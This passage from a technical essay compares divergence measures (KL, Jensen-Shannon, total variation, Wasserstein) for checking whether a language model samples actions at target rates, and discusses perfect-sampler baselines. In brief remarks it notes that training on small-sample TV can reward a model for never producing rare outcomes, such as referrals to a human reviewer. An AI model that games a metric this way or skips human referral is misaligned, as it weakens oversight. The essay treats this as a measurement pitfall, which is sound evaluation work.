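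Binning, which merges actions into broader categories, removes an empty cell by joining it to a nonempty one. Merging can lower KL in either direction but never raise it. In the rock, paper and scissors example, KL(p̂‖q) falls from 0.043 to 0.038 if we merge rock and paper, to 0.025 if we merge paper and scissors, and to 0.012 if we merge rock and scissors. Merging rock and paper leaves TV unchanged but lowers KL, because both were sampled too rarely but by different proportions. A merger keeps all the information that separates the two distributions only when the ratio p̂(x)/q(x) is the same for all the merged actions. A summary of the data that keeps all this information is called sufficient, which is the "sufficiency" in the title of Kullback and Leibler's paper.

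When the actions are numbers on a continuous scale, they have to be binned, and the choice of bins can determine the whole result. Suppose a model should pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1 but always answers 0.42. KL(p̂‖q) is ln 10, or 2.30, with 10 equal bins and ln 100, or 4.61, with 100, and it keeps growing as the bins get narrower.

### What a paper has to report

To reproduce a KL value, a reader needs to know which distribution comes first, the base of the logarithm, the smoothing and the bins. Published descriptions often omit some of these details. Zhao and colleagues define their measure as a histogram-based approximation to KL(p̂‖q), which gives the direction but not the bins, the base or the treatment of empty cells. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, give the smoothing formula and say they apply it "when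 necessary", but do not state the smoothing constant ε alongside the formula.

The terms "forward" and "reverse" are ambiguous without a formula, because their meaning depends on which distribution the writer takes as the reference. Formulas also need checking. For example, one line in the paper on sampling adapters inverts the ratio inside the logarithm, which would make every divergence negative, although the next line is correct.

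For the running example, it would be enough to report "KL(p̂‖q) = 0.043 nats, three categories, 100 replies, no smoothing". Printing the counts 4, 14 and 82 beside the target is better, because readers can then compute the divergence in either direction with any smoothing constant.

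## What does Jensen-Shannon divergence add, and when do the three measures disagree?

KL divergence becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an action that the other one produces. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint. The midpoint m gives each action the average of its two probabilities, m(x) = (p(x) + q(x))/2, and

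JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m).

In the example, KL(p̂‖m) is 0.0127 nats and KL(q‖m) is 0.0106, so the JS divergence is 0.0117 nats.

| Action | Target q | Empirical p̂ | Midpoint m | Share of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.0066 |
| Paper | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.0027 |
| Scissors | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0117 |

As with KL, rock accounts for more than half of the total.

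The usual reference for Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is Lin (1991), *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, which introduced a class of measures that still work when one distribution lacks some of the other's actions. *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) traces the divergence to a 1969 paper by Sibson, who called it the information radius. Neither Jensen nor Shannon proposed it; according to *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020), the name comes from applying Jensen's inequality to Shannon's entropy. JS equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions (0.6960 − 0.6843 in the example), and Jensen's inequality guarantees that this difference is never negative.

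### Why it stays finite

The midpoint m gives every action at least half of its probability under p, so p(x)/m(x) is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. The same is true of q. Both KL terms are therefore at most ln 2, and so is their average, the JS divergence. It reaches this maximum, 0.693 nats or 1 bit, when the two distributions have no action in common. It is also symmetric, since exchanging p and q does not change the midpoint.

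*Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page in the documentation of the information theory library dit, explains the measure with two urns of coloured balls. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws a ball, and the JS divergence is the average amount of information that the ball's colour gives about which urn was picked. For the model, one urn is a source with the observed frequencies, the other is a perfect sampler, and the colour is the reply. Each source starts with a probability of 50 percent. A reply of "rock" lowers the probability of the source with the observed frequencies to 29 percent and "paper" lowers it to 41 percent, while "scissors" raises it only to 54 percent. On average a reply gives 0.0168 bits of information, which is the JS divergence. It can never exceed one bit, because that is all the information in a choice between two equally likely urns.

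An action that only one distribution produces, with probability a, adds ½ × a × ln 2 to JS, or about 0.35a. In the earlier case with one unreadable reply, KL(p̂‖q) was infinite, but JS rose only from 0.0117 to 0.0148. JS requires no smoothing, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

The same limit is a weakness when the missing action matters. For the agent that should refer one case in 100 to a human reviewer but never does, KL from the target to the agent is infinite, while JS is only 0.0035 nats. JS is about the same for a coin that should be fair but lands heads 58 percent of the time. *Inequalities between the Jenson-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* describes the general pattern for two actions. If one distribution stays fixed and an action's probability under the other falls towards zero, JS approaches a value below ln 2, while the sum of the two KL divergences grows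 without limit.

### Divergence or distance, nats or bits

The JS divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a counterexample that amounts to three coins: one always lands heads, one always lands tails, and one is fair. The JS divergence between the first two is 0.693 nats. The divergence between each of them and the fair coin is 0.216 nats, and the sum of these two divergences, 0.432, is less than 0.693.

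The square root of the JS divergence, called the JS distance, obeys the triangle inequality for all distributions. In the example, the direct route becomes 0.833 and the detour 0.929. The standard citation is Endres and Schindelin (2003), *A new metric for probability distributions*, which introduced a bounded metric closely related to the JS divergence. The full proof, a long calculus argument, is in the lecture notes.

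The triangle inequality matters when an experimenter wants to separate sampling error from model error. Suppose the model's true probabilities π are (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). The JS divergence is 0.0004 from p̂ to π (sampling error) and 0.0077 from π to q (model error). These sum to 0.0081, less than the measured 0.0117. The corresponding JS distances, 0.0206 and 0.0878, sum to 0.1084, just above the measured distance of 0.1080. A measured JS distance, like a measured TV, can never exceed the sum of the two errors.

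Papers and software often use "distance" and "divergence" interchangeably, and many don't state the base of the logarithm, so the 100 replies can produce four different numbers.

| | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 0.0117 | 0.0168 |
| JS distance | 0.108 | 0.130 |

Converting nats to bits means dividing the divergence by ln 2 (0.693) but the distance by the square root of ln 2 (0.833). The largest number in the table is 11 times the smallest, even though the model is the same.

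SciPy's widely used Python function *jensenshannon* returns the Jensen-Shannon distance, in nats unless the user chooses another base. A GitHub user pointed out that an R package returned the divergence under the name "distance", while SciPy returned its square root. An analyst who switched from the R package to SciPy without noticing this could conclude that a model had become nine times worse.

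Thresholds are just as easy to confuse. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger model checks them. In *AdaSD*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the JS distance in bits to decide whether to accept a drafted token, and they mention an earlier method that sets its threshold on the JS divergence. A threshold of 0.1 on the distance is equivalent to 0.01 on the divergence. With a limit of 0.1, the rock, paper and scissors replies would pass on either divergence but fail on either distance.

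### How the measures limit one another

TV, KL and JS all equal zero only when the distributions are identical, and a value of one restricts the others. The best-known restriction is Pinsker's inequality:

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2 × TV(p, q)².

In the example, 2TV² is 2 × 0.12² = 0.029, which is below the measured KL(p̂‖q) of 0.043. To prove that KL is always at least 2TV², we can merge all the actions that are more likely under p than under q into one category and all the others into a second. Merging leaves TV unchanged and cannot raise KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two actions. If the first action has probability a under p and b under q, then KL and 2TV² are both zero when b equals a. As b moves away from a, KL changes at the rate (b − a)/(b(1 − b)) and 2TV² at the rate 4(b − a). Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, KL grows at least as fast as 2TV².

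Turned round, the inequality says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that this becomes useless when KL is above 2, because the limit is then greater than 1 and TV can never exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound still works there:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(p‖q))).

Suppose a model should choose evenly among 100 numbers but always answers 42. Its TV is 0.99 and KL(p̂‖q) is ln 100, or 4.61. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.52 on TV, which is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound gives 0.995. Pinsker's inequality is tighter for small divergences. In the rock, paper and scissors example, it limits TV to 0.147, while the Bretagnolle-Huber bound gives 0.206.

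Canonne's note includes a short proof of the second bound. The smaller of each action's two probabilities, summed over all actions, is 1 − TV, and the larger sums to 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this product is at least B², where B is the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over all actions. B is also the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) over actions drawn from p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log B is at least −½ × KL(p‖q). Hence 1 − TV² ≥ B² ≥ e^(−KL(p‖q)), and rearranging gives the bound.

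For some targets, TV places no upper limit on KL, which can be infinite even when TV is tiny. But if every action has a target probability of at least q_min, then KL(p‖q) is at most 2 × TV²/q_min, which Corander and colleagues call the reverse Pinsker inequality. With q_min at 0.1, a TV of 0.12 allows a KL(p̂‖q) of up to 0.288. If the rarest action had a target probability of 0.001, the limit would be 28.8. TV and KL can therefore disagree much more when the target includes very rare actions.

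JS has limits on both sides:

½ × TV² ≤ JS ≤ ln 2 × TV.

The lower limit follows from Pinsker's inequality. The TV between the midpoint and each distribution is TV/2, so each KL term in the definition is at least 2 × (TV/2)², which is ½ × TV². The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two terms, so it is also at least ½ × TV².

Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most TV bits, or ln 2 × TV nats. In the urn example, a fraction 1 − TV of each urn's balls can be matched with identical balls in the other urn. A ball from this matched part gives the observer no information about which urn it came from, and a ball from the rest gives at most one bit. An observer who is told which part the ball came from therefore learns at most TV bits on average, and one who isn't told can't learn more. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits this limit to Lin's 1991 paper.

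The two limits on JS are far apart when TV is small. If the target is a fair coin and the model plays heads 60 percent of the time, TV is 0.1 and JS is 0.0051 nats, very near the lower limit. If the target is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the model plays (0.9, 0, 0.1), replacing a rare action with a forbidden one, TV is again 0.1 but JS is 0.069 nats. That is the highest value a TV of 0.1 allows, and nearly 14 times the coin's. *Lectures on Entropy* states that only identical distributions, or those with no action in common, reach the upper limit. The second pair is a counterexample, although the inequality is correct.

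*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the exact minimum of JS for a given TV. In nats, it is ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + TV/2. At a TV of 0.12, the exact minimum and the simpler formula ½ × TV² both round to 0.0072. They differ noticeably only when TV is large. At a TV of 1, the exact minimum is 0.693 and the simpler formula gives 0.5.

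The constants in these inequalities often differ between sources. Corander and colleagues and *Lectures on Entropy* both use the sum of absolute gaps, which is twice TV, so they write Pinsker's inequality with ½ in place of 2.

### Why small JS values can hide visible gaps

When a model is close to its target, JS is about one quarter of KL. If the gap d(x) = p(x) − q(x) is small compared with each action's probability, both directions of KL are approximately ½ × the sum of d(x)²/q(x). The midpoint is half a gap away from each distribution, which makes the squared gap a quarter as large. Each of the two KL terms that JS averages is therefore about a quarter of the KL between p and q.

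In the example, JS is 0.0117, between a quarter of KL(p̂‖q) (0.0108) and a quarter of KL(q‖p̂) (0.0131). The approximation fails for large departures. For a model that always answers scissors, JS is 0.117, about a third of KL(p̂‖q), while KL(q‖p̂) is infinite. However large the departure, JS is never more than a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, a result that *A Note on Bound for Jensen-Shannon Divergence by Jeffreys* also traces to Lin's paper. For nearby distributions, JS is only about half of this limit.

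Because KL and JS depend on squared gaps, they shrink quickly as the distributions get closer. Anyone who watched the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time for long enough would see that it is unfair, yet its JS divergence is less than 1 percent of the maximum. A paper that reports "JS = 0.005" without a TV or a table of frequencies can make such a coin look almost perfectly fair. In general, a JS of 0.01 nats is compatible with any TV from 0.014 to 0.14.

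The JS distance is easier to read in this range, because taking the square root undoes the squaring. If every gap doubles, the JS divergence roughly quadruples, but the JS distance roughly doubles, as TV does. Endres and Schindelin similarly note that their metric is approximately the square root of the chi-squared distance when the distributions are close.

### A case in which the ranking reverses

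Suppose the target distribution over three actions is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Model A's probabilities are (0.505, 0.495, 0), so it never takes the rare action. Model B's are (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), so it takes the rare action at the target rate but shifts 0.05 of probability from the second action to the first. We assume these are the models' true probabilities, so sampling error doesn't affect the comparison.

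| Measure | Model A | Model B | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.010 | 0.050 | A |
| KL(model‖target), nats | 0.0101 | 0.0051 | B |
| KL(target‖model), nats | infinite | 0.0051 | B |
| JS divergence, nats | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | B |

TV weights every misplaced unit of probability equally, and B misplaces five times as much as A. KL and JS also depend on the size of each gap relative to the action's probability. B's gaps are about a tenth of the probabilities they affect, so they contribute little once squared. A's gap on the rare action equals the action's whole probability, so the squared-gap approximation no longer applies and the contribution is proportional to the lost probability itself. For JS, this contribution is ½ × 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.0035, almost all of A's total.

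An action that the model never takes adds zero to KL(model‖target). The divergence is still positive because A shifts that action's probability to the two common actions. Both are then about 1 percent more probable than under the target, so the average log ratio is about 0.01.

KL(model‖target) and JS both rank B first, but they can also disagree. If B shifted 0.075 between the common actions instead of 0.05, its KL(model‖target) would be 0.0114, and A would rank first on that measure. B's JS would be 0.0029, which would still rank it ahead of A.

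Such reversals occur with real models. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever, 50 times for each version of the prompt. At a temperature of 1.3, the plain prompt produced *The Dark Side of the Moon* 88 percent of the time and *Abbey Road* 12 percent. They then added a nationality to the prompt and measured how far the answers moved from this baseline.

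| Nationality in the prompt | TV | JS divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.36 | 0.120 |
| Nigerian | 0.24 | 0.183 |

The American prompt changed more of the answers, but nearly all of the change was from one familiar album to the other. *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell to 52 percent and *Abbey Road* rose to 46 percent. With the Nigerian prompt, *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell by only 12 points, to 76 percent. A TV of 0.24 requires a loss of another 12 points, so *Abbey Road* must have disappeared. Albums absent from the baseline, including one by Fela Kuti, took the remaining 24 percent. JS is higher for the Nigerian prompt because a reply naming any of these new albums must have come from that prompt rather than the baseline. TV is the better measure of how many recommendations changed, and JS is the better measure of how easily one could tell the prompts apart from a reply.

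### Choosing a measure

Which ranking of models A and B is appropriate depends on the use. If the three actions are moves in a game with bounded payoffs, TV is the natural choice because it limits how much the departure can change the expected payoff, and A is the safer model. If the rare action is a referral to a human reviewer, A has a serious fault that barely affects TV but shows up in KL(target‖model). An experimenter who cares about a particular action should also report its frequency.

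KL in the other direction is the measure to use for judging how strongly the replies count against the target, since 2n × KL(p̂‖q) is the likelihood-ratio statistic. JS has no such direct link to a test against a fixed target. It is most useful when each distribution contains actions that the other lacks and neither is a natural reference, as with the album recommendations. It can also compare more than two distributions by averaging their KL divergences from their mean. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on making model evaluation more efficient, applies this version to the predictions of a group of models.

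TV, KL and JS do not depend on how similar the actions are to each other. For ordered or numeric actions, the Wasserstein distance is usually better because it also accounts for how far the probability has to move.

On a line, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of an answer at or below each point. For the model that should choose uniformly between 0 and 1 but always answers 0.42, the distance is 0.256, which is the average distance between 0.42 and a uniform random number. Unlike KL, it can be computed without grouping the answers into bins.

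The Wasserstein distance also limits the change in expected payoff. If moving an answer by one unit changes its payoff by at most L, the expected payoff changes by at most L times the distance. For a model that sets prices, the Wasserstein distance is often more informative than TV, which treats an error of one cent like an error of 100 dollars. However, the experimenter has to choose how far apart the actions are, which *Ground Metric Learning* calls the ground metric. The choice is obvious for prices, but for survey answers it requires assumptions, such as that "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as it is from "neutral". The result also depends on the units, so the same prices give a distance 100 times larger in cents than in dollars.

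One argument for reporting several measures is that a single one can miss a relationship that another reveals. Dubois and colleagues changed the decoding settings of a language model and tested how well two detectors could still recognise its text. They then correlated the detectors' performance with measures of how far the settings had moved the model's token probabilities. For TV, the correlations were −0.06 and +0.05. For cross-entropy between the same distributions, they were +0.50 and +0.53. A study that reported only TV would have found almost nothing. (Cross-entropy also depends on how spread out a distribution is, which may be why it did better.)

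But the developer of model A could publish TV, the developer of model B could publish JS, and each could truthfully claim that their model is closer to the target. An experimenter can prevent this by naming one main measure before collecting any replies, along with its direction, logarithm base and treatment of zeros, and reporting the others as secondary results. Any pass mark should be set on the main measure, because it can't be converted exactly to another measure afterwards. For example, a TV of 0.05 can correspond to a JS divergence anywhere from 0.00125 to 0.035 nats.

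## How far from the target does a perfect sampler appear to be?

Models A and B had known probabilities, so their distances contained no sampling error. When replies are sampled, even a perfect sampler rarely matches its target exactly. Its measured distance is zero only if each action's count equals the number of draws, n, times that action's target probability. This is impossible with 100 draws and an even choice among three actions, because 100 is not divisible by three. The distance is never negative and is positive whenever the match is inexact, so its average over runs is above zero at every finite n, unless the target puts all its probability on one action. This average is the perfect-sampler baseline.

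### Calculating the baseline

The average total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the actions' average absolute gaps. Under a perfect sampler, the frequency of an action with target probability q has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/n). If the action's expected count is large, the gap is approximately normal, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. Therefore

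average TV ≈ ½ × the sum over all actions of √(2q(1−q)/(πn)),

where π is the number 3.14, not the model's action distribution. In other words, the baseline is about 0.40 times the sum of the standard errors. For rock, paper and scissors with 100 draws, the standard errors are 0.030, 0.040 and 0.046, and the baseline is 0.046.

There is also an exact formula, and it is very old. Elezović (2026), in *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre*, recounts that Alexander Cuming put the problem to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1721, and that de Moivre published the answer for a fair coin in 1730. In its general form, the average absolute difference between an action's count and its expected count nq is

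2ν(1−q) × the probability of exactly ν occurrences,

where ν is nq rounded up to a whole number. For 100 draws from the running target, this gives 2.37 rocks, 3.18 papers and 3.64 scissors. Half the total is 4.6 replies, a TV of 0.0460, while the approximation gives 0.0462. A companion paper, *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (2026), derives the corrections to the approximation. When nq is a whole number, the approximation is too high by a fraction of roughly 1/(12nq(1−q)), which is less than 1 percent even for rock.

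The baselines for Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence are simpler. For small gaps, KL(p̂‖q) is about half the sum of (p̂(x) − q(x))²/q(x). Under a perfect sampler the average squared gap is the variance, q(1−q)/n. Dividing it by q leaves (1−q)/n, and adding this up over k actions gives (k−1)/n, because the target probabilities sum to one. Hence

average KL(p̂‖q) ≈ (k−1)/(2n).

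JS is about a quarter of KL for nearby distributions, so its baseline is about (k−1)/(8n). In this approximation, the KL and JS baselines depend only on the number of actions k and the number of samples n, not on the target probabilities.

The TV baseline depends on the target's action probabilities. For a given number of actions k, the approximate baseline is highest when all actions are equally likely, where it equals 0.40 × √((k−1)/n). The table gives the exact values for these uniform targets.

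| Equally likely actions | Average TV, 100 draws | Average TV, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.038 |

A perfect sampler with ten equally likely actions and 100 draws averages a TV of about 0.12, the same as the TV of the counts 4, 14 and 82 in the running example. That value would be no sign of a fault with ten actions, but in the rock, paper and scissors example it is 2.6 times the average for a perfect sampler. A TV therefore can't be interpreted without the number of actions, the number of draws and the target.

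The same counts give a KL(p̂‖q) of 0.043 against a baseline of 0.010, and a JS of 0.0117 against 0.0025. These ratios, 4.3 and 4.7, look worse than the TV ratio of 2.6 only because KL and JS grow with the square of the gaps between p̂ and q. Ten times as many draws therefore reduce the KL and JS baselines by a factor of 10, but the TV baseline by a factor of only 3.2.

### When the expected counts are small

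The normal approximation breaks down for actions that a perfect sampler would produce about once or less in n draws. If nq is below one, the frequency falls below q only when the action never appears. This happens with probability (1−q)^n and leaves a shortfall of q, so the average shortfall is q(1−q)^n. The average excess must be the same size, so the average absolute gap is exactly 2q(1−q)^n, as Berend and Kontorovich (2012) show in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*.

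With q = 0.001 and 100 draws, the exact average gap is 0.0018, while the normal approximation gives 0.0025. With q = 0.0001, the approximation is four times the exact value, because the approximation shrinks in proportion to the square root of q while the exact average gap shrinks in proportion to q. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications*, call these the "square root" and "linear" regimes.

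Berend and Kontorovich prove that, for probabilities between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, the average absolute gap is between 0.71 and 1 times the standard error. Adding these limits for rock, paper and scissors puts the TV baseline between 0.041 and 0.058.

The 2013 bounds for a whole distribution, which Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) restate in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, treat rare and common actions separately. Let

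Λ = the sum of q over actions with q < 1/n, plus 1/(2√n) × the sum of √q over the other actions.

The average TV is then at most Λ and at least Λ/4 − 1/(4√n), for any n ≥ 2. These bounds hold for any number of actions, even infinitely many, so they are useful for proofs about large or unknown sets of actions. But they are loose. In the running example, the upper bound is 0.080 and the lower bound is negative. Someone who knows the target can get a tighter estimate from de Moivre's formula.

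With many rare actions, the approximations can give impossible values. Suppose a perfect sampler draws 100 times from 1,000 equally likely actions.

| Measure | Approximate baseline | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| KL(p̂‖q), nats | 5.00 | 2.37 |
| JS divergence, nats | 1.25 | 0.53 |

TV cannot exceed 1 and JS cannot exceed 0.693 nats. The averages are high because 100 draws miss at least 900 of the actions. A reader who saw a TV of 0.90 without the baseline would probably conclude that the model had failed completely.

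The KL approximation can also be too low. An action with an expected count of 1 adds about 0.57/n to the average, where the approximation gives 0.50/n, but an action with an expected count of 0.1 adds only 0.24/n.

Simulation avoids these problems. The experimenter draws n actions from the target with a random number generator, computes their distance from the target, repeats this several thousand times and uses the average as the baseline. This works for TV, JS and KL(p̂‖q), and for any smoothed measure as long as the simulation uses the same smoothing as the measurement of the model. It doesn't work for unsmoothed KL(q‖p̂), because the average is infinite.

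### A random number generator as the reference

Misaki and Akiba compare models with such a generator in their study, *String Seed of Thought*. The prompting method of that name has a model write a complex random string and then manipulate it to choose an action. A model that names an action directly may choose a particular word or list position too often. Arbitrary characters are less subject to these biases, and simple arithmetic can turn them into a choice. For the running target, a model could add up the characters' numeric codes, divide by 100, and answer rock if the remainder is 0 to 9, paper if it is 10 to 29 and scissors otherwise.

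The characters do not have to be perfectly random, because adding up their codes reduces the bias. If each character independently had an odd code 60 percent of the time, the sum of three codes would be odd with probability 0.504. Misaki and Akiba prove bounds of this kind on the TV between the observed frequencies and an even target. Each bound has one term that falls as the string gets longer and another, for sampling error, that falls only as the number of sampled replies grows.

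Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the five targets described earlier. For each model, target and prompt, they collected 100 replies, computed the divergence from the target, and repeated this ten times. The ordinary prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the random string. For the reference row, they drew 100 actions from each target with NumPy, a Python library, again ten times.

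The JS divergences in the study are in nats. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.11728 on the coin with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of zero. A model that always answers "tails" has a JS divergence of 0.1173 nats, or 0.169 bits, so GPT-4o must have answered "tails" in all 1,000 calls. The KL divergence for the same replies is 0.3567. This must be KL(p̂‖q), because KL(q‖p̂) would be infinite if "heads" never appeared.

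The next table compares the generator's average JS with the approximate baseline, in thousandths of a nat. The standard error of each average is the published standard deviation divided by √10.

| Target | Generator's average | Standard error | (k−1)/(8n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.85 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Coin, 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.93 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Three equal actions | 3.36 | 0.78 | 2.50 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
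| Nine-way choice | 13.72 | 1.33 | 10.00 |

Four of the averages are within about one standard error of the approximation, but the nine-way average is 2.8 standard errors above it. Part of this gap is error in the approximation, since eight of the nine options each have an expected count of only 8. The exact baseline is about 10.5, which leaves a difference of 2.4 standard errors. With five targets and only ten runs each, that could easily be chance. All five averages are above the baseline, but if every target used the same ten seeds, the five results would not be independent.

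With the ordinary prompt, the models were mostly far from this reference. On the running target, their average JS divergence ranged from 49.5 thousandths of a nat for deepseek-r1 to 117.3 for deepseek-v3, which answered scissors every time. The next table gives the averages with String Seed of Thought in the same unit. A dagger marks averages within two standard errors of the generator's, counting the uncertainty in both.

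| Source | Fair coin | 0.3, 0.7 | Three equal | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | Nine-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v3 | 2.91† | 3.54† | 15.33 | 15.65 | 44.90 |
| gpt-4o | 4.41† | 9.59 | 7.09† | 9.75 | 34.15 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.94† | 13.13 | 10.34 | 17.35 | 18.67† |
| QwQ-32B | 3.39† | 2.47† | 1.82† | 1.30† | 11.48† |
| deepseek-r1 | 3.03† | 1.51† | 4.98† | 4.30† | 18.06† |
| Generator | 1.85 | 1.93 | 3.36 | 2.85 | 13.72 |

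By this standard, all the results from QwQ-32B and deepseek-r1 are indistinguishable from the generator's, as are two results from each of the other models, though GPT-4o's two are borderline. With the ordinary prompt, only QwQ-32B and o4-mini-high on the fair coin were that close.

Some of these daggers appear only because a reference based on ten runs is noisy. On the nine-way choice, the average of ten runs by a perfect sampler would be about 10.5, with a standard error of about 1.7. The results for deepseek-r1 and o4-mini-high, 18.06 and 18.67, are more than four standard errors above that. They look compatible with the generator because its average was uncertain and happened to be high. A simulated baseline from thousands of runs takes very little compute and would have distinguished both models from a perfect sampler.

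Noise can also look like an effect of the prompt. On the fair coin, QwQ-32B's average JS rose from 2.43 to 3.39 thousandths with String Seed of Thought, which Misaki and Akiba report as a 40 percent deterioration. The difference has a standard error of about 2.1 thousandths, so performance may not have deteriorated. They looked for a cause in 1,000 of the model's replies and found that 947 of the strings began with the digit 7. In 50 replies, the model used only the first character to choose. Of these, 45 had strings that began with 7, and they produced 43 tails and 2 heads. This bias is real, but it moves the overall frequency of tails by only about two percentage points, which adds about 0.2 thousandths to the average JS, too little to explain the rise.

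The method depends on the model's ability to do the arithmetic. On the nine-way choice, deepseek-r1's average TV was 0.446 with strings of 8 characters, 0.141 with 24 and 0.264 with 128, compared with a baseline of 0.105. Misaki and Akiba attribute the worse result with long strings to arithmetic errors. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, did much worse on the fair coin with the method than without it, with an average JS of 106.7 thousandths rather than 20.8.

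They also varied the number of actions from 2 to 64, still with 100 replies per run. When the actions are equally likely, a perfect sampler's average TV rises from 0.04 to 0.33 over that range. Without the generator's curve for comparison, every method would seem to become less accurate as the number of actions grows.

### Does subtracting the baseline correct the error?

Because the baseline depends on the target and on n, Arabi and colleagues subtract it to compare models across targets with different numbers of outcomes. Their excess TV is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler at the same n, which they estimate by simulation. For the running example, the excess is 0.12 − 0.046 = 0.074. With ten equally likely actions, a measured TV of 0.12 gives an excess of roughly zero.

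Excess TV averages zero for a perfect sampler, but subtracting the full baseline is generally wrong for other models. Suppose a coin should be fair and the model makes it land heads 70 percent of the time, so the true TV is 0.2. In 100 flips, the measured TV is the distance of the observed frequency of heads from 0.5. A sample with 75 heads gives 0.25 and one with 65 gives 0.15, and these deviations cancel on average. The absolute value causes a bias only when a sample has fewer than 50 heads, which happens about nine times in a million, so the average measured TV is 0.2000003. Subtracting the baseline of 0.040 gives 0.160, which understates the error by a fifth.

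The table shows the averages for 100 flips and several strengths of bias.

| Model's probability of heads | True TV | Average measured TV | Average excess TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.061 |
| 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.160 |

The upward bias of the measured TV is largest for a perfect sampler and almost disappears when the true gap is too large for chance to reverse its direction. Elezović shows that for any fixed difference between the coin's probability and the target, this bias shrinks exponentially as n grows. The baseline shrinks only as 1/√n, so for large samples from a clearly biased coin, the raw TV is a much better estimate than the TV minus the baseline. The right amount to subtract therefore depends on the model's true error, which the experimenter is trying to measure.

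A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling error. When deepseek-v3 answered scissors in every call, its measured TV of 0.30 was exact, but its excess TV would be 0.254.

Excess TV can rank a faulty model above a perfect sampler. The agent that should send one case in 1,000 to a human reviewer but never does always has a measured TV of 0.001 in 100 cases. A perfect sampler averages 0.0018, because it occasionally sends a case, and even one in 100 is ten times the target rate. The faulty agent's excess TV is therefore −0.0008. Arabi and colleagues point out the same danger in training, where for some targets a model rewarded for a low TV in small groups of replies does better by never producing the rare outcomes.

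These flaws matter less when two models are tested on the same target with the same n, because both have the same baseline and subtracting it changes neither their order nor the difference between them. They also matter less when the errors are large, because the correction is then relatively small. With 500 draws and ten equally likely outcomes, the baseline is 0.054, while the median excess TV of Arabi and colleagues' untrained model on unfamiliar types of distribution was 0.589. Excess TV is least reliable when the true error is about as large as the baseline, as in the second and third rows of the table.

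No other correction can remove the bias of TV completely, because no function of the counts has an average equal to the true TV for every possible model. The average of any such function is a sum of multinomial probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, so it is a polynomial in the model's probabilities. The true TV is not a polynomial, because it has a sharp corner where one of the model's probabilities equals the target probability.

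KL is more accommodating. From here on, π again means the model's action distribution. For any model,

average KL(p̂‖q) = KL(π‖q) + average KL(p̂‖π).

This holds on average, but not in every sample. The last term is the KL baseline for sampling from π, which is about (k−1)/(2n) as long as the model produces every action reasonably often. For the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the true KL is 0.0823 nats and the average measured value at n = 100 is 0.0873. Subtracting the baseline of 0.005 recovers the true value. The correction is too large for a model that never uses some of the actions, but in that case the correction is often small compared with the divergence. For the model that always answers scissors, it would lower KL(p̂‖q) from 0.357 to 0.347.

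### A distance without bias

The squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared gaps, can be corrected exactly. If ‖p‖² stands for the sum of the squares of a distribution's probabilities, the estimate is

D = ‖p̂ − q‖² − (1 − ‖p̂‖²)/(n − 1).

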